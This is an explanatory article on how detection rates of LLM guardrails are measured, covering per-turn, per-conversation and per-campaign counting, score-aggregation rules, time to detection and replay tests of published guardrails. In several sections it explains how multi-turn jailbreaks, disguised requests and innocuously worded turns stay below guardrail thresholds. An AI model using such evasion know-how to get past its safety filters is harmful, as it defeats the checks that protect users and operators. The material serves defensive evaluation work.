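# How to measure the detection rate of an LLM guardrail: counting by turn or by campaign, and the problem of fixed attack sets

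## What a guardrail does and what its detection rate counts

A guardrail is a separate filter that works alongside a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It inspects the user's input, the model's output, or the whole conversation, and flags or blocks what it scores as hostile. Developers add guardrails because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway, and because they can add a filter without retraining the model.

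The usual measure of a guardrail is its detection rate, the share of attacks that it catches. The same guardrail can have very different detection rates depending on whether the tester counts single messages, whole conversations, or everything that one attacker tries. The rate can also differ greatly depending on whether the guardrail's makers already knew the test attacks when they tuned it.

The attacks are called jailbreaks or prompt injections. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get round restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals. It defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The untrusted text may come from the user or, in indirect prompt injection, from a resource that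 the attacker controls and the model later takes in, like a web page. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, uses the term more broadly, for user prompts that alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. That definition would cover most jailbreaks, so two detection rates for "prompt injection" may be based on quite different attacks.

### Where it sits and what it returns

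A guardrail can check the user's prompt before the model receives it, the model's internal signals while it computes, or the finished reply. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts several dozen published designs by these positions. A check on the prompt can stop the model from running at all, which saves computation. A check on the reply has more information to use but must wait for the model to finish. Some designs examine single words, some a whole prompt or reply, and some the conversation history. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an attack spread across many messages.

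In systems where the model uses tools, a guardrail's position also determines which text it checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a toolkit for building such systems, says that input guardrails check only the user's initial input and output guardrails check only the final answer. Separate tool guardrails check the tool calls in between. Text that a tool fetches from a hostile web page would therefore bypass the input guardrail, and a tester has to decide whether to count it as a miss or leave it out of the test.

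Many guardrails compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag whatever scores at or above a threshold. Some vendors let the customer set the threshold. For example, Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that returns severity and confidence scores and lets the customer choose both the threshold and the response. Such a product has one detection rate for each threshold a customer might choose.

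### From four counts to a rate

Testing a guardrail requires a set of known attacks and known benign prompts. Each prompt then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP) and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign prompt is a false positive (FP), and a benign prompt that passes is a true negative (TN).

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, report counts for all four cells. They placed Jev, a filter that returns the probability that a prompt is harmful, in front of a small open model. They tested it on 720 prompts that two public collections label harmful and 250 benign ones. The benign prompts deliberately use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. At a threshold of 0.50, the filter blocked 698 harmful prompts and 24 benign ones. A second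 configuration, which used the same scores but blocked prompts outright only at 0.90, blocked 661 harmful prompts and 1 benign one. The rates below are calculated from these counts.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (TP) | 698 | 661 |
| Attacks missed (FN) | 22 | 59 |
| Benign prompts flagged (FP) | 24 | 1 |
| Benign prompts passed (TN) | 226 | 249 |
| Detection rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 96.9% | 91.8% |
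| False-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 96.8% | 95.7% |

The detection rate is also called recall. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common attacks are. This test has nearly three attacks for every benign prompt, while attacks are usually rare in ordinary traffic. F1 combines detection rate and precision into one number.

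Each column of the table is an operating point, meaning a threshold and the detection and false-positive rates that result from it. A detection rate is close to worthless without its false-positive rate, since a filter that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. F1 does little to fix this. It is about one point higher at the 0.50 threshold, although that threshold blocks 24 benign questions and the other blocks one, and an operator might reasonably prefer either. The F1 formula also leaves out true negatives, so the score would stay the same if the filter correctly passed another thousand benign prompts.

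The pooled figure also obscures a difference in detection rates between the two harmful collections. At 0.50, the filter caught 517 of 520 prompts (99.4%) from AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt harmful requests, and 181 of 200 (90.5%) from the harder XSTest. The pooled rate of 96.9% is closer to the AdvBench rate only because AdvBench supplies most of the prompts.

Researchers who want a measure that needs no threshold often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two benign cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random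 scores would give 0.5. AUROC shows whether the scores separate attacks from benign cases at all, but it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use, so two guardrails with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Turn, conversation and campaign

So far every prompt has stood alone. Real users hold conversations, and there the choice of unit begins to matter.

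Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant and has told it to keep one recipe secret. A customer sends ten messages. Six are ordinary questions about bread. In the other four, at turns 4, 6, 8 and 9, the customer tries to get the assistant to reveal the recipe. The guardrail flags only turn 8.

A turn is one message and the reply to it. The guardrail caught one of the four hostile turns, so its detection rate by turn is 25%. A conversation is an ordered series of turns that share a history. Testers commonly apply an any-turn rule, which counts a conversation as flagged if the guardrail flags at least one of its turns. The guardrail flagged the only hostile conversation, so a detection rate of 100% by conversation is also correct.

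A campaign is everything that one attacker does in pursuit of one goal, in one conversation or several. If the customer opens a fresh chat the next day and makes four more attempts, and the guardrail flags none of them, the per-turn rate falls to one in eight, or 12.5%, and the per-conversation rate falls to 50%. The per-campaign rate is still 100% if the tester counts one flag anywhere as a detection and the flag met any deadline the tester set. A late flag may be of little use, so testers sometimes report time to detection, the number of turns before the first flag. In the bakery's first chat, it is seven turns counted from the start of the conversation, or four counted from the first hostile turn.

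Some attacks make the per-turn rate hard to define. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations that break a policy as a whole although no single turn looks risky. Each turn's own score, *g*, stays below the turn threshold *τ*, but a second score, *G*, which takes earlier turns into account, reaches its threshold *θ*. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for harmless facts about a person, one at a time, until the answers together identify that person. A labeller who looked at each turn separately would find none of them hostile, so the per-turn rate would have a denominator of zero.

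Most studies of multi-turn attacks measure single conversations and use them as a stand-in for campaigns. The first benchmark that Mishra and colleagues built consists of 1,200 separate eight-turn conversations, which they call sessions. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tests detectors on 2,400 conversations, once with the whole conversation as one input, truncated if it exceeds the detector's limit, and once turn by turn under the any-turn rule. Neither study follows an attacker who abandons one chat and opens another. The stand-in is fair for an attacker who stays in one chat, but it leaves out whatever an attacker learns in one conversation and uses in the next.

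### Why detection and attack success do not add up to one

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal against the whole system, guardrail and model together. It is tempting to read it off the detection rate, so that a guardrail which catches 90% of attacks lets 10% succeed. But an attack succeeds, as Wang and colleagues define it, only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces harmful content. For a guardrail whose flags always block in time, this gives:

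attack success rate = (1 − detection rate) × (share of missed attacks that draw a harmful reply)

The second factor depends on the model. In the Jev experiment, the filter missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts (3.1%). The model refused five of those and answered 17 (2.4% of the 720). Without any filter, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts, so the filter reduced the number of answers by 510. The filter flagged 698 prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of them anyway.

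The gap is much wider in tests by Wang and colleagues, who ran nine attack methods against an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 13 different guardrail configurations. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks too improbable to be normal language. On average it let 95.8% of attacks through, but only 23.9% succeeded, compared with 23.7% when there was no guardrail. The filter did almost nothing, but a reader who saw only the attack success rate might have credited it with stopping three quarters of the attacks.

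In their tests of Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, the attack success rate was almost the same whether the guardrail was placed before the protected model (22.7%) or after it (22.5%). Yet Llama Guard passed 70.4% of attacks in the first position and only 22.5% in the second. Most of this apparent gain in detection arises because the pass rate for a filter on replies counts only harmful content that gets past the filter, so an attack that the model has already refused doesn't count as a miss. For all three guardrails that they tested on replies, the pass rate and the attack success rate are identical. A difference in pass rate between an input filter and an output filter therefore partly reflects the model's own refusals.

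Detection can also overstate protection, because a flag may arrive too late. If the bakery's assistant gave away the recipe at turn 6, the conversation still scores 100% for detection even though the attack succeeded. With ordinary product settings, a flag can arrive too late even within a single turn. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs an input guardrail in parallel with the model to save time, so the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode that sends pieces of the reply to the user while the scan is still running. Once the scan finds something inappropriate, the guardrail blocks the later pieces, but the user has already seen the earlier ones.

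### What "caught" can mean

A guardrail can flag content without blocking it. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* explains that customers can still receive the filter's findings for categories where they have turned blocking off. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes blocking as the default, but developers can suppress it and handle violations themselves. The service described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* only detects, leaving any action to the customer's own code. A detection rate for such a product may therefore count flags that, in a given deployment, are only logged.

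Someone also has to decide which prompts count as attacks and which replies count as harmful. Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade replies from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only if the reply got a 5, so a more lenient cut-off could only have raised their success rates. Cognetti and Krishnamachari identified refusals by searching for 14 set phrases and treated almost everything else as an answer. One of them checked a random sample of 40 harmful prompts that the unfiltered model was counted as having answered, and found that six of the replies were safe. If that share held for all 527, the model alone would have given a harmful reply to about 62% of the harmful prompts instead of 73%, though a sample of 40 leaves a wide margin of error.

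Labels for single turns are probably even less reliable. At turn 4, the bakery's customer might have asked only what makes the loaf taste different from other people's. One labeller would call that the start of an attack, and another would call it curiosity. If it is labelled as curiosity, the conversation has three hostile turns instead of four, and the per-turn detection rate rises from 25% to 33%.

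## The arithmetic of turns, conversations and campaigns

Once labellers have agreed which turns are hostile, elementary probability connects the detection rate by turn with the rate by campaign. Suppose the guardrail flags each hostile turn with probability *r*, independently of what it did on the others. It misses one turn with probability 1 − *r*, and it misses all *n* hostile turns of a campaign with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Under the any-turn rule, a campaign escapes only if the guardrail misses every hostile turn in it. This gives:

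per-campaign detection rate = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, the chance that the guardrail misses every hostile turn in a campaign is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It therefore flags about 89% of campaigns, even though it misses 80% of hostile turns. The table gives the chance of at least one flag for three per-turn rates.

| Flag rate per turn | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
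|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

A campaign detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of hostile turns per campaign. To flag 90% of campaigns, a guardrail must flag about 21% of hostile turns if each campaign has ten, or about 54% if each has three.

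### Benign conversations collect flags too

The formula also applies to benign turns, with the false-positive rate in place of *r*. A guardrail that flags 1% of benign turns will flag 18% of benign conversations that last 20 turns. To flag only 1% of those conversations, it would have to flag only 0.05% of benign turns, or one in 2,000. A threshold that looks safe on single prompts can therefore be unusable for long chats under an any-turn rule.

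In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) replayed recorded conversations one user turn at a time under the any-turn rule. One of their detectors, a conventional classifier with a threshold chosen on complete prompts, flagged every conversation, so it missed no attacks but had a false-positive rate of 100%. Its accuracy was therefore 63.4%, the share of harmful conversations in the test set. Repeated chances to raise a false alarm probably explain only part of this result, since a single turn of a conversation is a different kind of input from a complete prompt.

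### When flags cluster

The formula assumes that detections on different turns are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose a guardrail detects only one style of attack, which is used in a fifth of campaigns. It flags every turn in those campaigns and no turns in the others. If all campaigns have the same length, it detects 20% of turns and 20% of campaigns, however long the campaigns are. For ten-turn campaigns, the formula would have predicted a campaign detection rate of 89%.

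Most real guardrails probably fall between these two cases. Suppose half of all campaigns use a style that the guardrail flags 40% of the time, independently at each turn, and the other half use a style that it never flags. The average per-turn rate is again 20%. Over ten turns, the guardrail flags at least one turn in 99.4% of the first group and none of the second, so it detects 49.7% of all campaigns. This kind of variation always makes the campaign rate lower than the formula's prediction, because extra flags on a campaign that already has one don't raise the rate.

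If every campaign has *n* hostile turns, the campaign rate is at least the per-turn rate and at most *n* times the per-turn rate, capped at 100%. It is lowest when the flags are concentrated in as few campaigns as possible and highest when they are spread over as many as possible. With a per-turn rate of 20% and ten turns, the campaign rate can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so the per-turn rate alone is a poor guide to how many campaigns the guardrail will flag.

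Clustering also affects false alarms. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built a model that marks the user turns which contribute to an unsafe outcome. They ran it on 587 benign conversations written to resemble unsafe ones, where it should have marked nothing. It marked 731 of the 3,683 user turns (19.8%), but those turns were in only 248 conversations (42.2%). If the marks had been independent and every conversation had the average 6.3 user turns, about 75% of conversations would have had at least one mark. The marks probably cluster because alarming words in one turn tend to recur in later turns of the same conversation.

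The model is designed to locate evidence, so these marks aren't the flags of a deployed guardrail. But the counts show that the independence formula can be badly wrong, and here it overstates the harm to benign users. The same model also gives one verdict per conversation, which was wrong for 120 of the 587 (20.4%), about half the any-turn figure.

A tester with a log of flags does not need the formula and can count flagged turns and flagged conversations directly. The formula is useful mainly for showing the risk of converting one published rate into the other.

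### What happens after a flag

The choice between the per-turn and per-campaign detection rates should depend on what a flag does. If a guardrail flags 95% of hostile turns and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.05²⁰, so the per-campaign detection rate is practically 100%.

Suppose, though, that a flag blocks only the turn it falls on and the attacker can continue. The guardrail then stops all 20 attempts in 36% of campaigns (0.95²⁰), and at least one hostile turn gets through in the other 64%. If the first flag instead ends the attacker's access, a hostile turn gets through only when the guardrail misses the first attempt, which happens in 5% of campaigns.

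An operator can also choose something in between, such as ending access at the third flag. The attacker then gets nothing through only if the guardrail flags the first three attempts. If access ends at the *k*th flag, at least one turn gets through in 1 − *r*ᵏ of campaigns, provided the attacker is willing to make at least *k* attempts. Stricter rules also cut off more benign users. The table shows the effects on attackers and benign users for 20-turn conversations, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% per turn and independent flags throughout.

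| Response to flags | Campaigns with at least one hostile turn through | Benign conversations cut off |
|---|---|---|
| First flag ends access | 5.0% | 18.2% |
| Second flag ends access | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Third flag ends access | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Flags block only their own turn | 64.2% | none |

The benign column is probably too optimistic, which makes waiting for a second or third flag look better than it is. In the test by Subramanian and colleagues, benign conversations with at least one flag averaged nearly three. If false alarms cluster like this, a rule that waits for the third flag would cut off many more benign users than the table suggests.

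"Ending access" also has to mean ending all of the attacker's access. If the first flag closes only the current chat, and the attacker can open another and continue, the figure goes back to 64%. A hostile turn that gets past the guardrail is not necessarily a successful attack, since the model may still refuse.

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that blocks each turn it flags. Mishra and colleagues instead recommend a graded response. The system first warns the user and asks what they intend, then adds friction such as extra authentication, then switches to a more cautious model or stricter instructions, and ends the session only if the risk persists. Neither column of the table fits a graded response well, because the effect of an early flag depends on how the attacker reacts to the warning.

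### How two guardrails can swap places

The limits given earlier assumed campaigns of equal length. When lengths differ, the campaign rate can fall far below the turn rate, and the ranking of two guardrails can depend on whether detection is counted by turn or by campaign.

Suppose a test has 90 campaigns with 2 hostile turns each and 10 with 50 each, for a total of 100 campaigns and 680 hostile turns. Guardrail A flags every turn of the 10 long campaigns and nothing else. Guardrail B flags only the first turn of each campaign.

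| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns flagged in the 90 short campaigns | 0 of 180 | 90 of 180 |
| Turns flagged in the 10 long campaigns | 500 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Detection rate by turn | 74% | 15% |
| Detection rate by campaign | 10% | 100% |
| Campaigns with a hostile turn through, if flags block only their own turn | 90 | 100 |
| Campaigns with a hostile turn through, if the first flag ends access | 90 | 0 |

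A's detection rate is much higher than B's by turn but much lower by campaign. The pooled per-turn rate gives a 50-turn campaign 25 times the weight of a 2-turn campaign, so the ten long campaigns account for almost three quarters of all turns. A tester can remove this weighting by computing the per-turn rate within each campaign and then averaging over campaigns, which gives 10% for A and 45% for B.

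The last two rows suggest that an operator should choose based on what a flag does. If a flag ends access, B stops every campaign at its first turn, so its 15% rate by turn doesn't matter. If a flag blocks only its own turn, B lets through 580 hostile turns to A's 180, despite its perfect campaign rate. The example is artificial, but a test set that mixes quick attempts with a few very long conversations will have a milder form of the same problem.

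### Rules that combine the scores of several turns

The any-turn rule flags a conversation if at least one turn reaches the threshold, which is equivalent to comparing the conversation's highest turn score with the threshold. The rule therefore ignores repetition, so ten turns that each score 0.6 get the same result as one turn that scores 0.6 and nine that score zero.

An average might seem to be the remedy. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, examines a version that gives later turns more weight. If turn *i* has score *s*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the conversation's score is:

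weighted average = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

The weights rise evenly from 1 on the first turn to 2 on the last. Corll proves that this score has a ceiling. If every turn has the same score *s*, the formula becomes *s* × (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ), which equals *s* regardless of the number of turns. An attacker who keeps up the same mildly suspicious behaviour for 20 turns therefore scores no higher than after one.

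The result extends to unequal scores. Let *M* be the highest score in the conversation. Replacing every score with *M* cannot lower the numerator, and it makes the average equal to *M*, so the original average is at most *M*. If every turn scores below the threshold, the average does too, so a weighted average can never flag a conversation that the maximum misses at the same threshold. It will often miss conversations that the maximum flags.

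Corll slightly overstates the case in saying that a persistent attack scores the same as a single suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. Four turns of 0.5 do average 0.5. But if the first three turns score zero and only the last scores 0.5, the weights are 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, and the average is (2 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.17. The average therefore separates the two cases, but it does so by lowering the score of the isolated turn, whereas a guardrail should raise the score of the persistent attack. Guida and colleagues also object to averaging because it dilutes an isolated signal.

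Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = peak + *ρ* × (share of turns that match) + diversity + escalation bonus + resampling bonus

The guardrail scores each turn by matching its text against five categories of suspicious phrases, with weights between 0.2 and 0.5. The peak is the highest turn score. The share of turns that match is the fraction with a score above zero, and *ρ* is 0.45 by default. Diversity adds 0.15 for each category after the first. Three or more consecutive turns with rising scores add an escalation bonus of 0.2, and a run of near-identical messages adds a resampling bonus of 0.7. The total cannot go above 1, and the guardrail blocks at 0.7.

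In Corll's main example, four turns all match the category for attempts to change the model's role, so each scores 0.5. The weighted average is 0.5, and the conversation passes. Under the new formula, the peak is 0.5 and all the turns match, so the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, and the guardrail blocks the conversation. The table shows other four-turn conversations.

| Turn scores | Maximum | Weighted average | Peak plus accumulation |
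|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 (one category) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 (one category) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.9 (two categories) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last row shows dilution at its worst, where three harmless turns bring a blatant attack down to 0.30 under the average.

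Despite its name, Corll's formula doesn't accumulate much. Its persistence term depends on the share of matching turns, not their number, so four matches in four turns and 20 matches in 20 turns both score 0.95. Steady behaviour still has a maximum score, only 0.45 higher than before. If every turn scores 0.3, the total is 0.75, just over the threshold. With *ρ* below 0.4, the same attack would stay under the threshold however long it went on. Harmless turns still dilute the score. If three turns in four score 0.3 and the other scores zero, the total is 0.64 and the guardrail doesn't flag the conversation.

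A running sum does grow with the number of turns. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s and detects a change in a series of noisy measurements. They first convert each turn's risk score, a number between 0 and 1, into its log-odds *Λ*ₜ, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. They then subtract a baseline *κ*, the average log-odds in benign conversations, and add what remains to a running total:

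*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *Λ*ₜ − *κ*), starting from *G*₀ = 0

The guardrail raises an alarm when *G*ₜ reaches a chosen level *A*. Suppose benign turns usually score 0.1, which gives a baseline of about −2.20 in log-odds, and the attacker's turns each score 0.3, or about −0.85. Each hostile turn then adds 1.35 to the total. With *A* set at 5, the alarm comes on the fourth hostile turn, when the total reaches 5.4, although each turn scores well below a per-turn threshold such as 0.5. Because the total can't go below zero, a long innocent opening can't offset the hostile turns that follow.

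A running sum can also raise false alarms, because benign scores fluctuate too. If they fluctuate at random around the baseline, the sum will eventually cross any fixed alarm level in a long enough benign conversation. A false-positive rate per conversation therefore needs a stated conversation length, as it does with the any-turn rule.

The choice of threshold can also distort a comparison of these rules. The weighted average never exceeds the maximum, and the maximum never exceeds peak plus accumulation. If all three use a threshold of 0.7, peak plus accumulation will therefore flag every conversation, attack or benign, that the others flag. For a fair comparison, each rule needs its own threshold, set so that all three flag the same share of benign conversations.

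The same logic applies to combining several checks on one turn. The guardrail by Guida and colleagues has four, which look for a harmful objective, false claims of authority, escalation across turns and harmful content in the reply. It blocks the turn if any check detects danger. This prevents the other checks from diluting that detection, but the false alarms add up. Four independent checks that each wrongly flagged 2% of benign turns would together block 7.8% of them.

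### Harm with no turn above the threshold

None of these rules can do much with turns that give no sign of hostility. Mishra and colleagues call the problem conversational risk accumulation. With *g* again as the score of a turn alone and *G* as the score that takes earlier turns into account, they set three conditions for a session *S* with turns *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

- *y*(*S*) = 1, meaning that the session as a whole violates the policy.
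- The maximum of *g*(*t*ᵢ) over the session is less than the turn threshold *τ*.
- For some *G*, the maximum of *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) is at least the session threshold *θ*.

Under the second condition, no turn reaches *τ*, so the any-turn rule with *g* flags nothing, however many turns there are. In the formula at the start of the section, *r* is zero, so 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ is zero for every *n*. A weighted average also fails, because it can't exceed the maximum. Peak plus accumulation and CUSUM can succeed if the turns are slightly suspicious, but they have nothing to add up if the turns look entirely ordinary. Corll accepts this limit and leaves out attacks in innocuous language, on which the phrase matching found nothing.

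Whether a session meets the definition depends on the guardrail as well as the conversation. With a lower *τ*, the any-turn rule would catch some of these sessions, but it would also raise more false alarms on benign turns. The third condition is meaningful only once the tester fixes a particular *G* and reports its false-positive rate. Otherwise, a score that rates every conversation as maximally risky would satisfy it for any harmful session.

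The definition doesn't rule out the any-turn rule, since its third condition is one, applied to scores that take the history into account. The important factor is how much of the conversation the guardrail reads before it scores a turn. In the replay by Qiu and Li, their own detector missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51.2% of benign ones when it scored each user turn alone. When it scored all the user's turns so far, with the same threshold and the same any-turn rule, it missed 4.2% and flagged 22.0%. A false-positive rate of 22% is still too high for most products.

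A guardrail that scores the conversation so far can also change its verdict. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) computes a risk score after each turn but uses the final score as the verdict on the conversation. If the scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, a live monitor would raise an alarm at the second turn, but the final verdict would be "safe". Researchers who report a conversation-level rate need to state whether they count an alarm at any turn or only the final verdict.

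### Time to detection

Testers measure time to detection in several ways. Hu and colleagues define it as the number of the first turn whose score reaches the threshold:

*t̂* = the smallest *t* for which *p*ₜ ≥ *τ*

Here *p*ₜ is the risk score of the conversation up to turn *t*. If no score ever reaches the threshold, *t̂* is infinite.

If the guardrail flags each hostile turn independently with probability *r*, the first flag comes on average at hostile turn 1/*r*, which is the fifth turn when *r* = 0.2. The chance of at least one flag within the first *k* hostile turns is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. At *r* = 0.2, the guardrail flags 89% of ten-turn campaigns but only 49% of them by the third turn, so an attacker who needs only three turns has about an even chance of finishing without being flagged.

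Counting from the start of the conversation makes a guardrail look late when the attack opens with a long harmless stretch. Counting from the first hostile turn avoids this but needs a label for when the attack began. Yan and colleagues instead use the turn at which the model first complies with the harmful request. Their detection lead is the number of that turn minus the number of the turn with the first alarm, so a positive lead means that the alarm came before the harm. In their tests, five guardrails that judge each turn separately all had negative average leads, between −0.07 and −0.89 turns, so on average they reacted after the model had complied. A lead exists only if the model complied. Hu and colleagues note that some datasets label every jailbreak attempt as positive, while others label only the successful ones. In the first kind, many conversations will have no lead.

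Other measures depend on where the conversation ends. *SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks, divides the position of the detecting turn by the length of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues define their measure relative to the labelled start of the attack, but their results count the turns left before the session ends. A higher number is better when counting turns left, but worse when counting turns elapsed.

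If the bakery's assistant gives away the recipe at turn 6 of the ten-turn chat, with the first hostile turn at 4 and the flag at 8, the different conventions give these values:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of the first flagged turn | 8 |
| Turns before the flag, from the start of the chat | 7 |
| Turns before the flag, from the first hostile turn | 4 |
| Detection lead over the model's compliance | −2 |
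| Turns left after the flag | 2 |
| Position as a share of the conversation | 0.8 |

Only the detection lead shows that the flag came too late.

A guardrail's design can delay detection. One signal that Mishra and colleagues use is a trend fitted to the model's refusals over a window of recent turns, six by default. They argue that this signal can't detect an attack until at least a full window after the attack begins. That seems too strong, since the trend's slope changes as soon as the newest value differs from the earlier ones. But a detector that did need a full window would be of little use in their eight-turn test sessions.

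Another weakness of average time to detection is that testers usually leave out missed attacks, which have no finite detection time. This can favour the worse guardrail. Suppose one guardrail flags 20 out of 100 campaigns, all at turn 2, and another flags the same 20 at turn 2 and 60 more at turn 6. The first averages 2 turns and the second averages 5, although the second has flagged at least as many campaigns at every turn.

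Reporting the share of all campaigns flagged by a given deadline avoids this, because missed attacks stay in the denominator. The deadline can be a turn number or an event. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as live defenders against AI-generated scams, counts an intervention as timely only if it comes before the scammer makes the unsafe request. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, intervened in 58 of 240 scam conversations (24%), but only 50 of those interventions (21% of scam conversations) were timely. It also intervened in 19 of 60 legitimate conversations (32%), a higher rate than for scams.

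## Recorded conversations scored by turn and as a whole

Testers usually use replay to find out where in a conversation a real guardrail raises flags. They run stored conversations, each labelled as an attack or as benign, through the guardrail and compare its flags with the labels. Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, and testers can score the same conversations in more than one way. The results depend heavily on where the conversations and labels came from.

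### The same request in one message or several

In an early experiment, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, 2024) wrote harmful requests that could be sent to a model as one message or as several, with nearly identical content. They disguised each request with a simple word code because undisguised ones almost never worked. They labelled 382 test cases by hand, across eight models.

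On average, the requests succeeded 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% when divided. These averages are similar, but some requests succeeded in only one format. Of the requests that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only when divided.

Those figures measure the models' own refusals. Gibbs and colleagues also tested guardrails built on language models, some of which saw only the current message and some the whole conversation. They counted blocked attacks under the any-turn rule. To measure false positives, they used 1,200 harmless requests in the same code and another 1,200 harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse. The guardrails' results also changed with the format, and it was hard to catch the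 attacks and still let the harmless requests through. A judge they designed did both when it ran on a strong enough model, but every guardrail did poorly on a weaker one. All these models are now several generations old. The design is still useful because the content is the same in both formats, so any consistent difference must come from how the request is divided.

In their survey the following year, Wang and colleagues tested whether guardrails that consider the whole session do better against multi-turn attacks. But they defined the false-positive rate as the share of benign queries flagged. An operator can't work out from that rate how many long benign conversations a session-level guardrail would interrupt.

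### One set of conversations, two ways of scoring

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* keeps the conversations fixed and changes how the guardrail reads them. The guardrail, BAGEL, averages the scores of some or all of its nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts. The researchers drew 2,400 conversations from three datasets, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, SafeMTData and the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. They ran each conversation through BAGEL twice, once as a single text, cut to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) if longer, and once turn by turn under the any-turn rule. They also tested three other guardrails for comparison. None of the four was trained on multi-turn conversations.

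The published results have columns for F1, "attack success rate" and false-positive rate. The "attack success rate" here is the miss rate, because the test had no protected model for an attack to succeed against. The table below converts it to a detection rate.

| Guardrail | What it scored | Attacks flagged | Benign conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, 5 of 9 classifiers | Each turn | 94.6% | 89.4% | 0.648 |
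| BAGEL, 5 of 9 classifiers | Whole text | 89.4% | 74.8% | 0.660 |
| BAGEL, all 9 classifiers | Each turn | 82.0% | 59.7% | 0.664 |
| BAGEL, all 9 classifiers | Whole text | 84.5% | 50.8% | 0.704 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Each turn | 29.1% | 23.9% | 0.375 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Whole text | 11.4% | 6.2% | 0.192 |
| ShieldGemma | Each turn | 22.5% | 19.6% | 0.312 |
| ShieldGemma | Whole text | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.258 |
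| ToxicDetector | Whole text | 51.4% | 6.7% | 0.647 |

With five classifiers, turn-by-turn scoring misses 5.4% of attacks but flags 89.4% of benign conversations, so a flag is very weak evidence of an attack. F1 barely reflects this. The reported rates imply that about 48% of the conversations were attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.65, and BAGEL's turn-by-turn F1 is 0.648. ToxicDetector has practically the same F1, although it flags about half of the attacks and very few benign conversations.

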